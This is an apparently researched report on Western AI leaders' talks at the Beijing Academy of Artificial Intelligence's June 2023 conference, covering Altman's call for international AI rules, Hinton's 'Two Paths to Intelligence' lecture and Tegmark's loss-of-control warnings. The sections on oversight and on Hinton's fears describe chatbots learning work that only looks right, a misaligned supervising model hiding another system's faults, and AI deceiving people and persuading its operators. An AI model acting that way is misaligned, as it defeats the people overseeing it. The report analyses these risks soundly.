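# Western AI leaders at the June 2023 Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence conference

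## The conference, its host and its speakers

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a Chinese research institute, held its yearly conference in Beijing on 9 and 10 June 2023. The speakers included several of the best-known people in Western AI. Sam Altman ran OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Hinton and Tegmark warned that people might lose control of machines smarter than themselves, while LeCun thought careful engineering would prevent this. Altman and Tegmark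 also asked China to help make AI safe, at a time when the US government was trying to keep China from getting advanced computing technology.

### The host

BAAI, known in Chinese as Zhiyuan, was founded in November 2018. According to LongPort's *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), an advance notice of the event, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies including Baidu, ByteDance, Xiaomi and Meituan helped set it up, with support from the science ministry. Li, in *OpenAI CEO*, an article for the trade outlet JW Insights, names both the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government as supporters. *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, calls BAAI a private non-profit. It is a non-profit, but "private" poorly describes a body that national and city governments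 both back, and whose 2023 conference opened with speeches by a vice minister and a deputy mayor.

Its technical reputation came largely from WuDao, a family of very large AI models. Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), the fullest press account of the conference, describes the 2021 version as having been the largest in the world. BAAI released the third generation at the 2023 meeting. Li also relays a Bloomberg report that Microsoft president Brad Smith had named BAAI as one of three front-runners in AI innovation. By Synced's figures, BAAI had built a network that included close to a hundred affiliated senior academics, a society of more than a thousand young researchers, and an online community of over 120,000 people working in AI.

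The conference had run every year since 2019, making 2023 its fifth edition. It already regularly featured prominent foreign speakers, including Bengio, who gave a keynote at the opening in 2021. That year's programme had 29 themed forums, according to SegmentFault. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) gives the event's local nickname as the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the variety show that much of China watches on television at the lunar new year. AI risk was newly prominent in 2023, largely because of five developments in the preceding months.

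### The setting in June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text), on 30 November 2022. The launch "kick-started an AI frenzy in China", according to *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023), a Bloomberg story published by Caixin. OpenAI did not offer the service in mainland China, so most users there relied on a virtual private network and a foreign phone number. Chinese companies hurried to supply substitutes, and Baidu's Ernie Bot was among the first. Altman was therefore addressing an audience that knew ChatGPT well but could not openly sign up for it.

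In March 2023 Tegmark's institute published the open letter usually known as the pause letter. Its signers, including Bengio and Russell, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. PingWest's transcript of the conference's first morning, *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023), shows the host introducing Tegmark as the man behind a petition to pause AI research, with a thousand signatures, a few of them from people in the hall. Tegmark corrected this description, telling the audience that almost everything the conference had discussed could continue and that the pause would mainly affect some Western companies. This mattered to a Chinese audience because no Chinese laboratory then had a model beyond GPT-4 to stop training.

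The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the extinction statement on 30 May, ten days before the conference opened. It was a single sentence calling the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it. LeCun did not. According to *AI Safety in China #1*, the first newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, Chinese researchers also signed, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who advises the science ministry on AI governance. The statement committed nobody to any particular action, which made it much easier to sign than the pause letter. Altman, whose company the pause would have affected most directly, signed the statement but not the letter.

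Meanwhile, the US and Chinese governments were moving away from cooperation. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department had restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for training AI models and the equipment to make them. The rules covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, which American laboratories were buying in bulk. Global Times described the controls as sanctions and linked them to talk in Washington of "decoupling" the two economies. The controls did not stop scientific exchange, though. An Nvidia representative spoke at the Beijing conference, according to ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*.

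China was also writing its own AI rules. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content, published draft measures for generative AI services, which produce text or images on request, as ChatGPT does. According to Concordia AI, the draft required training data and generated content to be truthful and accurate, and gave companies three months to retrain a model after a report that it had produced banned content. The truthfulness requirement is close to impossible for a language model to meet, because it can state falsehoods fluently, a weakness LeCun discussed in his talk. The final version, published on 13 July, dropped both requirements and seems to exclude research that is not open to the public. Global Times called the April text a draft law awaiting review by lawmakers, confusing it with the national AI Law, a separate project that the State Council,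 China's cabinet, put on its legislative plan in June. Concordia AI notes that the July measures do not address loss of control over advanced systems, the danger Hinton and Tegmark had come to talk about.

### The two days

The conference probably ran for two days, 9 and 10 June 2023. Synced has it closing on 10 June, and LongPort's notice lists the same two days, with Hinton's closing speech at 4:40 on the Saturday afternoon. China Policy gives the dates as 9 to 11 June. The venue was in Zhongguancun, the technology district in Haidian, in north-west Beijing.

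China Policy counted more than 200 scholars and practitioners taking part, some of them online. That figure probably covers only speakers and panellists, since Synced describes a packed auditorium for Altman's talk alone. ETCentric reports about a dozen notable American and British speakers. Their Chinese counterparts came from the leading universities and from Baidu, Huawei and the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

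Officials spoke first on Friday 9 June, including Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, who gave a keynote that morning. *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives only highlights of the speech because it is a translation of a report in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, presented the new models after the opening ceremony. LeCun then spoke by video link, apologising for his absence, and took questions from Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor who was also BAAI's chief scientist for machine learning. Tegmark followed in person. He opened in Chinese, switched to English for a talk called "Keep AI under control", and then sat down with Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor and former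 president of Baidu.

Saturday's main event for Western visitors was a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. BAAI ran it jointly with Concordia AI, whose founder was on the programme. Altman opened it by video at nine in the morning with a talk and a question session, during the Asian leg of a tour of more than twenty countries. Russell held a public conversation with Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a Turing laureate at Tsinghua. Hinton closed the day with a lecture called "Two Paths to Intelligence".

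| Speaker | Position in June 2023 | Day | Session | How they appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta; professor, New York University | 9 June | Keynote, then questions from Zhu Jun | Video |
| Max Tegmark | Professor, MIT; co-founder, Future of Life Institute | 9 June | Keynote, then dialogue with Zhang Yaqin | In person |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | 10 June | Opening talk of the safety forum | Video |
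| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | 10 June | Safety forum, dialogue with Andrew Yao | Press accounts do not say |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor, University of Toronto; had just left Google | 10 June | Closing talk of the safety forum | Press accounts do not say |
| Christopher Olah | Co-founder, Anthropic | 10 June | Safety forum, as announced beforehand | Press accounts do not say |

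Whether Hinton and Russell attended in person matters a little, because a scientist who travels to Beijing has more chance of private conversation than one who appears on a screen. Synced reported only that the conference mixed virtual and in-person sessions. Its report mentions the big screen for Altman but not for Hinton or Russell, which is weak evidence of how the two attended.

The table lists Olah on the basis of LongPort's notice, which also announced Brian Christian, an American author whose book on alignment was coming out in Chinese. Concordia AI confirms that people from DeepMind and from Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, spoke at the forum, but does not name them. The wider programme included David Holz, founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, the Turing laureate Joseph Sifakis and the Nobel chemist Arieh Warshel. Synced adds that researchers who created several widely used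 Western models and datasets, including Google's T5 and Meta's OPT, attended, and that many of these researchers had travelled to Beijing. ETCentric's dozen is therefore best read as a count of famous names, and the working researchers who attended may have mattered as much for ordinary scientific contact.

Safety was one of many themes at the conference. Synced's list of topics includes brain-inspired computing, autonomous driving, AI for the life sciences, computing infrastructure and open-source software, and most of the Chinese speakers came for those subjects, though China Policy noticed a particular focus on risk and ethics. The foreign press wrote mainly about Altman, and anyone who knows the event only through that coverage will mistake it for a safety summit.

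### How far the record can be trusted

PingWest, a Chinese technology site, published nearly verbatim live captions of Friday's two main talks, by LeCun and Tegmark, including the questions. It warned that the captions were a rough draft. ChatGPT wrote the Chinese summary above them, so that summary has no independent value. Most of the captioning errors are harmless, such as "Chet, JVT" for ChatGPT, but a few are misleading. LeCun appears to advise using less reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because it is "extremely efficient". He must have said "inefficient", since he had complained earlier in the talk about the huge number of trials it needs. Another garbled passage, where Tegmark shows the extinction statement, could make readers think LeCun had signed it. The video also froze occasionally, once during Zhu Jun's question about what happens if the safety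 component of LeCun's proposed design fails to work as specified, so the captions have only part of the question, but LeCun's answer is complete.

The captions can also be used to check the newspapers. Global Times quotes Tegmark welcoming Chinese "wisdom and leadership" so that the world can have a wonderful future with AI, but paraphrases the end of his sentence as "by continuing to focus on the technology's development". In the PingWest captions the sentence ends "by keeping it under control", which means nearly the opposite and was the title of his talk. The Global Times article also leaves out Tegmark's reason for praising China's Global Security Initiative, a foreign-policy programme, which was that it mentioned preventing AI risk. Quotations in Global Times are usable where another source supports them, but its paraphrases are not reliable.

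Saturday's talks are harder to document because only press reports cover them. Synced prints long quotations from Altman and Hinton that read like uncorrected machine transcription. It has Altman calling for "API governance" and for trust in "powerful API systems". He was talking about AI, or about AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do), since nobody would convene an international body to govern programming interfaces. Global Times has what is clearly the same sentence, with the words "increasingly powerful AI systems". Synced also has him saying of China, "I think it gives them the difficulty in solving many different AI systems", which makes no sense. Li gives the intelligible version: "given the difficulties in solving alignment for advanced AI systems", the work needs the best minds from around the world.

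Li, Caixin and the Indian paper that ran the story under Sarah Zheng's byline all carry the same Bloomberg report, so they count as one source for what Altman said. Bloomberg, Global Times and Synced provide three accounts of his talk that may be independent, and they agree on its substance.

Hinton's lecture is the least well sourced of the five. Of these accounts, only Synced quotes him at any length, and it has him worrying that bad actors will use superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field, for "manipulating electrodes". The next sentence, about people already doing this in the United States, shows he said "electorates". Concordia AI, which attended as co-host, summarises the talk in one line: superintelligence may come sooner than he used to think, and keeping control of it will be hard. That matches the gist of Synced's report, so his general position is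 well supported, though his exact words are uncertain. Concordia AI also gives a one-line summary of Russell's conversation with Yao. Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023) reports it more fully, but the English text appears to be machine translated and needs the same care.

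## Altman's case for international rules and shared safety research

Altman opened the safety forum on the morning of 10 June with a talk that was more political than technical. He argued that AI would soon be powerful enough that countries would have to manage its dangers jointly, and that scientists could start by sharing what they knew about making it safe. Much of this was familiar from a post about governing superintelligence that he and two OpenAI colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had published on the company's website on 22 May. The post helps clarify what he meant where press accounts of the speech are thin or disagree.

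### The keynote

He began briefly with present-day AI, saying that most of the world's attention had gone to the problems of today's systems, which were serious but which he was confident people would solve. He worried more about what would come next. Global Times reports his prediction that within a decade AGI systems "may surpass" human expertise in nearly every domain and could eventually out-produce some of the largest companies. *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023), an article in the science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, uses "will surpass" instead. "May" is probably closer to what he said, because the May post called almost the same outcome "conceivable" within ten years. He was more definite by September 2025, when, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, he expected this to happen before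 the end of the decade.

Altman said AI would create shared wealth and raise living standards for everyone, and "we must manage the risk together in order to get there". The press accounts include no explicit reason why the risk must be managed jointly. One reason is that an accident or attack involving a very capable system would cross borders. Another is that a developer that slows down for safety falls behind competitors that do not. Altman made the second argument explicitly three years later, when he wrote in the Financial Times that an international body could guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing".

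Altman then said that great powers, despite their differences, had found ways to work together even in the most difficult times. His example was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

Altman made two proposals. The first was a set of international norms and standards for AGI, written through an inclusive process, with what Science and Technology Daily calls "equal uniform guardrails" in every country. The second was cooperation to build trust that developers were making powerful systems safely. *OpenAI CEO calls for global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023), an earlier Global Times report on the talk, reports that this trust had to come "in a verifiable way", so outsiders would need some means of checking developers' claims. Altman added that he did not expect this to be easy.

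MLex's *OpenAI CEO calls for China contribution in global cooperation on AI regulation* (2023) reports that Altman named AGI governance as one area to start with. According to Synced, he saw the international scientific community as the constructive place to begin. He thought researchers should share technical advances in AGI safety more openly and widely while respecting intellectual property rights, and that this would deepen cooperation and draw more investment into safety research. He ended this point with the Chinese proverb about a journey of a thousand miles.

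Bloomberg presented all this as a call for China to play a key role in shaping AI guardrails, which is a little stronger than the words it quotes. Altman asked for Chinese researchers' help with a technical problem and for a rule-making process open to every country. He does not address the Chinese government or assign it a task in any of the quotations.

### The alignment research he cited

Altman cited OpenAI's work as an example of what researchers could share. The company was trying to build AI systems that act as helpful and safe assistants, and he said this work had made GPT-4's responses better aligned with human values.

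OpenAI's main method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers from a chatbot and mark the better ones. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. OpenAI then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. They usually can with a recipe or a short summary, but often can't with a long proof or a large computer program, so the chatbot may learn to produce work that only looks right.

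Scalable oversight, which Altman suggested exploring, is a set of attempts to get round this limit by having AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. In the simplest version, an assistant model points out possible mistakes in the work, and a person checks them before giving a verdict. OpenAI researchers tried this on summaries in 2022 and found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed. That is encouraging, but people can check a summary against a text unaided if they take enough time. Safety researchers worry about work that no person could check alone. The supervisor then has to rely on the assistant, which may have the same blind spots as the system under review or, if it is itself misaligned, may hide that system's faults.

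### The questions from Zhang Hongjiang

After the talk, BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, asked Altman whether OpenAI would open-source its models, meaning publish them so that anyone could run and modify them. OpenAI had kept its strongest models closed, while BAAI had open-sourced its new WuDao models the day before. Altman said OpenAI planned to open-source more models but did not say which ones or when. Bloomberg linked the plan to the company's safety efforts.

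Publishing a model can help safety because outside researchers can examine it far more closely than one they reach through a company's website. But a developer cannot recall a published model, and users can train away its safeguards. Uniform guardrails would also be hard to enforce if freely copied AGI systems were widespread.

OpenAI kept the promise more than two years later, in August 2025, when it released two sizes of a model with open weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a network behaves. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, notes that this was OpenAI's first open-weight language model since GPT-2 and that the company kept its most valuable intellectual property private. Gordon (2025), in *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up*, treats the release as a response to Chinese competitors, whose open models had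 spread widely in the meantime. On that reading, the release owed more to commercial pressure than to the safety reasoning of June 2023.

Altman also told Zhang's audience that OpenAI would try to build GPT-5 at some point, "but not anytime soon and we don't know exactly when". GPT-5 came out more than two years later, in August 2025, in the same week as the open-weight models. Altman added that he hoped the company could one day return to robotics, which it had worked on in its early years.

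Altman gave two reasons for wanting China's contribution. The one newspapers quoted was that alignment needed talent from every country, including China. The other was that developers needed much more input, because making AI safe for everyone required understanding what users wanted in different countries and contexts. The second reason raises an awkward question, because Chinese users' wishes are not the same as the Chinese government's content rules, and Altman did not say which should count. The May post had avoided this problem by proposing that any international agency deal only with the gravest risks and leave each country to decide what an AI may say.

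### What the proposals left out

The atomic agency is a demanding comparison because its work is so concrete. Countries that have signed safeguards agreements declare their nuclear material, and inspectors visit, take samples, seal containers and install cameras to check that none has gone missing. The agency counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If its board finds a country in breach, it can report the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

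Press accounts of Altman's Beijing speech mention no equivalent of nuclear inspectors, the eight-kilogram threshold or reports to the Security Council. Three weeks earlier, an OpenAI post had proposed part of such a system. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. Altman may have thought that foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories were a poor subject for a first invitation to cooperate, or reporters may have left out that part of the speech.

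Even if there were an inspector, it is unclear what they would measure. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes that missiles and warheads have detectable signatures, whereas it is much harder to count algorithms, let alone work out everything a given algorithm can do. The article adds that a fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, while a single AI model can both advance research and help to kill people. Computing power is easier to count, since chips are physical objects and large data centres use a lot of electricity. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods get more out of the same chips. It was also an especially bad subject for an exchange between the American and Chinese governments in 2023, because Washington was trying to deny China advanced chips, and a Chinese declaration of how many it held would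 have shown American officials where their controls were failing.

OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, omitted the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. Altman's condition about intellectual property would have allowed every company to withhold the same information. Safety research also overlaps with product research. Human feedback, for example, makes a chatbot safer but also much more pleasant to use, so a company that shares the method helps its competitors. If each laboratory could decide what counts as a trade secret, the laboratories would probably share mostly research that was of little use to competitors.

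The nuclear precedent is also weaker evidence about great powers than Altman suggested. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) recounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 and kept going while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their arsenals, which supports his claim that rivals can cooperate in bad times. But China did not join until 1984, and the agency has never had authority over the weapons of the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China. Those powers agreed mainly on inspecting other countries. In AI, the United States and China are the leaders and would have to accept inspection themselves, and either could veto a penalty in the Security Council.

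According to SiliconANGLE, Altman's July 2026 Financial Times article proposes a forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". The penalty for breaking the rules would thus be losing access to advanced American AI. This might work on a country without strong models of its own, but it would have much less force against China, which has them. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China is also courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question because laboratories train their models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. It cites Brookings Institution analysts who urged the G7 governments to accept the industry's help only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

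### The European objection

Critics of Altman's tour complained that OpenAI was resisting binding rules where a government was writing them. Bloomberg's report on the Beijing speech ended with this complaint. In London at the end of May, Altman had said that OpenAI might pull out of the European Union if it passed proposed laws holding companies accountable for how people used their systems. Because Altman asked for uniform guardrails in all countries but threatened to leave the first large market to draft some, he invited the suspicion that he preferred guardrails that did not exist yet.

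He retreated within days, writing on Twitter that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave. The objection got stronger on 20 June, soon after the conference, when Time magazine reported, based on European Commission documents, that OpenAI had lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. OpenAI answered that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

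A better defence is that the May post argued that society could handle today's systems much as it handles other technologies, but that superintelligence needed special treatment. Someone who holds this view can consistently oppose a strict law on chatbots and ask for an international inspectorate for something far more powerful. The view is also convenient for a company that sells chatbots, because the rules it favours would fall mostly on future products. The law that the EU passed in 2024 shows that rule-makers could fill in the details that the Beijing proposals lacked. A new AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, the law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The law binds only firms that do business in Europe, so it leaves Altman's international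 problem unsolved.

### OpenAI's policy on China after 2023

Altman sought help from Chinese researchers who could not officially use OpenAI's products. ETCentric, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI restricted access in Hong Kong as well as on the mainland. Many Chinese developers nevertheless built on its models through the API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the models. In late June 2024 OpenAI emailed developers in China that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries and territories on 9 July. Chinese cloud companies quickly offered free credits to anyone who switched to their models. The block did not directly affect safety research, but it ended one of the few everyday connections between OpenAI and the people whose help Altman had asked for a year earlier.

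His language changed in the same month. Fortune (2024) summarises a newspaper article in which he divided the field into democratic and authoritarian AI and urged the democratic countries to use their lead. He still wanted new international bodies, and mentioned the organisation that coordinates internet domain names as one model, but their purpose was now to make a democratic vision prevail. In his Beijing speech, he had described a common effort against a common danger.

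OpenAI used competition with China to argue for lighter regulation in the United States. In March 2025 it sent the Trump administration its recommendations for a national AI plan, when state legislatures had 741 AI bills pending. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, on the need to neutralise the benefit China might get if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". In the same submission, OpenAI described DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had startled American investors that January, as subsidised and controlled by the Chinese state. In a second submission that October, OpenAI warned that China was building electricity supply much faster than the United States and asked Washington to catch up.

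In 2023 Altman asked Congress for a federal agency to license and audit powerful models. When he appeared before the Senate in May 2025, the hearing was, according to Fortune (2025), all about winning the race to dominate AI. The senators chose that subject, so the hearing is weak evidence of Altman's private views. Together with the two submissions, though, it shows that in public OpenAI consistently described China to American officials mainly as a competitor through 2025.

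On 13 May 2026, as President Trump arrived in Beijing to meet Xi Jinping, Lehane told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a global governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), the body could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments could build it by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes that other countries were setting up. This proposal is more specific than anything in accounts of the Beijing speech, since it names existing organisations that could examine models. Lehane also wanted Washington to require government researchers to test the most advanced models in a classified setting, but that secrecy would make it hard for other countries, including China, to verify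 the results.

In Beijing in 2023, Altman asked for norms from an inclusive process. Lehane's 2026 proposal would also put an American in the chair and give China a seat, on the ground that the United States can use its technical lead to set the terms. This may be the only form an American administration could accept, and even that was doubtful. White House officials had earlier indicated that they would reject global governance of AI. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, told Fox Business (*OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*) that talks were worth exploring but would be "a little bit limited", with standards against cyberattacks by rogue actors the most likely result. OpenAI was also among the companies complaining that Chinese developers trained competing systems on the outputs of American models.

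Before Xi's visit to the United States in September 2026, Altman told Fortune that both presidents should get the Nobel peace prize if they reached a deal on AI. "I don't think this is hard," he said. "This is like a one-page document." *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports the remark sceptically, noting that the two governments had held no official AI talks since 2024 and that officials had ended up squeezing the subject into trade negotiations. One page is probably enough to state that neither country should lose control of its AI, but inspections and chip counts would be harder to agree on. Altman showed better judgement in Beijing, when he said he had no illusions about verification being easy.

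On 21 September, OpenAI called for the United States to lead work on global technical standards for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) notes that the standards would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and raises the question of whether Beijing would trust Washington to write them. The company also proposed new ways to track the risk of misaligned AI, which partly specify what an inspector would measure (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). A day later, an OpenAI executive told Capelouto (2026) that communication between the United States and China was a "starting place" (*OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China*). The two governments discussed AI that week, though Roytburg reports that Trump was publicly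 rejecting guardrails at the time.

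## Hinton and Tegmark on losing control of machines smarter than people

Hinton and Tegmark asked whether anybody could control a machine much smarter than its makers, whereas Altman had described dangers that governments could manage by working together. Hinton argued that digital machines learn in a way that brains cannot match, and admitted he did not know how people would stay in charge of them. Tegmark, who had spoken the day before, thought he knew in outline how people could do so.

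### Two ways to build a mind

Hinton left Google in early May 2023, partly because he was 75 and partly because, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he had changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with human intelligence. He explained the change in his Beijing lecture, "Two Paths to Intelligence". Synced's quotations from it leave out several steps of his reasoning. The steps about copying, teaching and pooling knowledge come from a lecture with the same title that he gave in Cambridge on 25 May, and he very probably repeated them in Beijing sixteen days later. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which co-hosted the Cambridge lecture, reproduces his abstract in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

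A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. An engineer can save the weights from a digital computer to a file, load them onto another machine and get the same answers. Hinton calls such a network immortal because its knowledge survives the loss of any one machine. This approach requires a lot of power and very precise chip manufacturing, since every chip has to do the same arithmetic exactly.

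Hinton's other path, which he calls mortal computation, uses the physics of the device to do the arithmetic. The current through a resistor equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. A neural network's computation is mostly multiplying inputs by weights and adding the results, so such a circuit could do it with very little energy. But cheap analog parts differ from one another in ways nobody has measured, so training has to find weights that suit one particular device.

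Nobody can then copy the weights to another device. Suppose a network on device A works best when a certain connection multiplies its input by 0.6. The component there happens to amplify by 1.2, so training settles on a stored setting of 0.5. On device B the same component amplifies by only 0.8, so an engineer who copies the 0.5 across gets a connection that multiplies by 0.4. With errors like that across a trillion connections, the copy is useless. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) makes the same point about brain-like hardware in general, where a network is tied to its physical device in a way that no digital program is. When the device fails, the network's knowledge is lost.

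### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Mortal hardware also needs its own learning method. Backpropagation, the standard method, compares the network's answer with the right one, then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. At every layer it multiplies by that layer's rate of change, which requires an exact mathematical description of what the layer did. No such description is available for analog parts whose behaviour is unknown.

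Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022 to get round this. The network processes two kinds of input. Some are real examples, such as a picture of a handwritten 7 with the label "7", and others are false ones, such as the same picture with the label "3". Each layer has a score of its own, its "goodness", which is the sum of the squares of its units' activities:

G = y₁² + y₂² + y₃² + …

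Training pushes the goodness G above a threshold θ for real examples and below it for false ones. In Hinton's formula, the probability that an example is real is σ(G − θ), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To raise the goodness, the algorithm changes each weight into an active unit in proportion to 2xy, where x is the activity at the start of the connection and y the activity at its end. Both values are available at the connection, so the algorithm doesn't need to send anything back from later layers or have a formula for the rest of the network. Before a layer passes its activities on, the algorithm scales them to a standard length, because their original length would give the next layer the previous layer's score. To classify a new picture, the network tries every label and picks the one with the highest goodness.

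Synced called the results, which Hinton had published in his 2022 paper, impressive on both MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Only the MNIST results fit that description. Hinton's network got about 1.4 per cent of the test digits wrong, roughly what backpropagation achieves with a similar network, though training took about three times as many passes through the data. On the photographs it got about 41 per cent wrong, against 37 per cent for backpropagation. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) describes the same pattern across later studies.

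Researchers have since done much better on the photographs. A 17-layer network in *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) gets 89.37 per cent of them right without any backward pass, although a 152-layer network that uses backpropagation within blocks of layers reaches 95.52 per cent. Hinton started this work to save energy, but Forward-Forward has not done so on ordinary chips. In *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025), it used 4.1 to 6.3 times the energy of backpropagation. A different forward-only method did save energy in the same tests, so the problem is specific to Forward-Forward on this hardware. Hinton meant it for analog devices, which the tests did not cover. Synced reported that he hoped to run networks with a trillion weights on minimal power, but nobody had built such machines at anything like that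 scale.

In a later interview, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, Hinton recalled that he became convinced digital computation had an advantage over the brain while trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. He dates his alarm to the beginning of 2023, a few months before the Beijing lecture.

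### How copies pool what they learn

The advantage is that digital copies can share what they learn almost perfectly. Suppose two machines hold identical copies of a network, and a certain weight in both stands at 0.50. One machine trains on French novels and calculates that this weight should rise by 0.04. The other trains on chemistry papers and calculates that it should fall by 0.02. The machines exchange these figures, take the average, a rise of 0.01, and both set the weight to 0.51. They do this for every weight at once. Afterwards the copies are still identical, and each has learned from the novels and the chemistry papers although it read only one of them. With K copies, the rule for each weight is

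new weight = old weight + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_K) / K

This works only because the same weight does the same job in every copy, which isn't true on mortal hardware. If device A needs a weight of 0.5 and device B needs 0.75 to get the same effect, the average of the two is wrong for both.

A mortal computer can still teach another one. The younger machine adjusts itself until its outputs resemble the older one's, much as a pupil learns from a teacher. Hinton calls this slow and painful, and a rough calculation shows why. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes just under 16 bits, so a twenty-word sentence can carry at most about 310 bits. Two copies of a network with a trillion weights exchange a trillion numbers every time they synchronise. Much of that is redundant, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but it is still enormous.

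On this view, the brain is a mortal computer. Its connections are suited to its own neurons, and people pass on what they know through speech, writing and example. Hinton added that backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge, and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". He told the Beijing audience that superintelligence might come much sooner than he used to think. In May he had told the New York Times that he once expected it to take 30 to 50 years or longer.

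Hinton's case is strongest on the quantity of knowledge machines can acquire. LeCun had mentioned the day before that developers train language models on one or two trillion tokens. A trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion words, which would take a person about 17,000 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Thousands of machines that share their weight changes can get through that much text in months.

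The step from knowledge to intelligence is less secure. The same figures show that a digital network learns much less from each word than a child does, since a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of that text. Pooling also brings diminishing returns, and a thousand copies do not learn a thousand times as fast as one because many of them find much the same correction. Hinton could still be right if machines have enough data and computing power to make up for this inefficiency, and he hedges his claim with "probably" and "may". But his argument compares ways of sharing knowledge, and it does not establish when a machine will reason better than a person.

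### Hinton's fears and his small hope

The most immediate danger Hinton named was misuse by people. Bad actors would want to use superintelligent systems to manipulate electorates and win wars, and he thought some were already using AI for both. But he worried more about what the systems might do themselves. They would learn to deceive people extremely well, and a machine that can deceive people can get them to do whatever it needs. In an example that plainly alluded to the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, he said that someone who wanted to invade a building in Washington would not have to go there, only to convince other people that they were saving democracy by invading it. "I can't see how to prevent this from happening," he said.

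The example counters the common reassurance that a program without arms or legs can do little harm, since a persuasive program can get people to act for it. It also weakens the idea of a human operator as the last safeguard, because the program can persuade the operator too.

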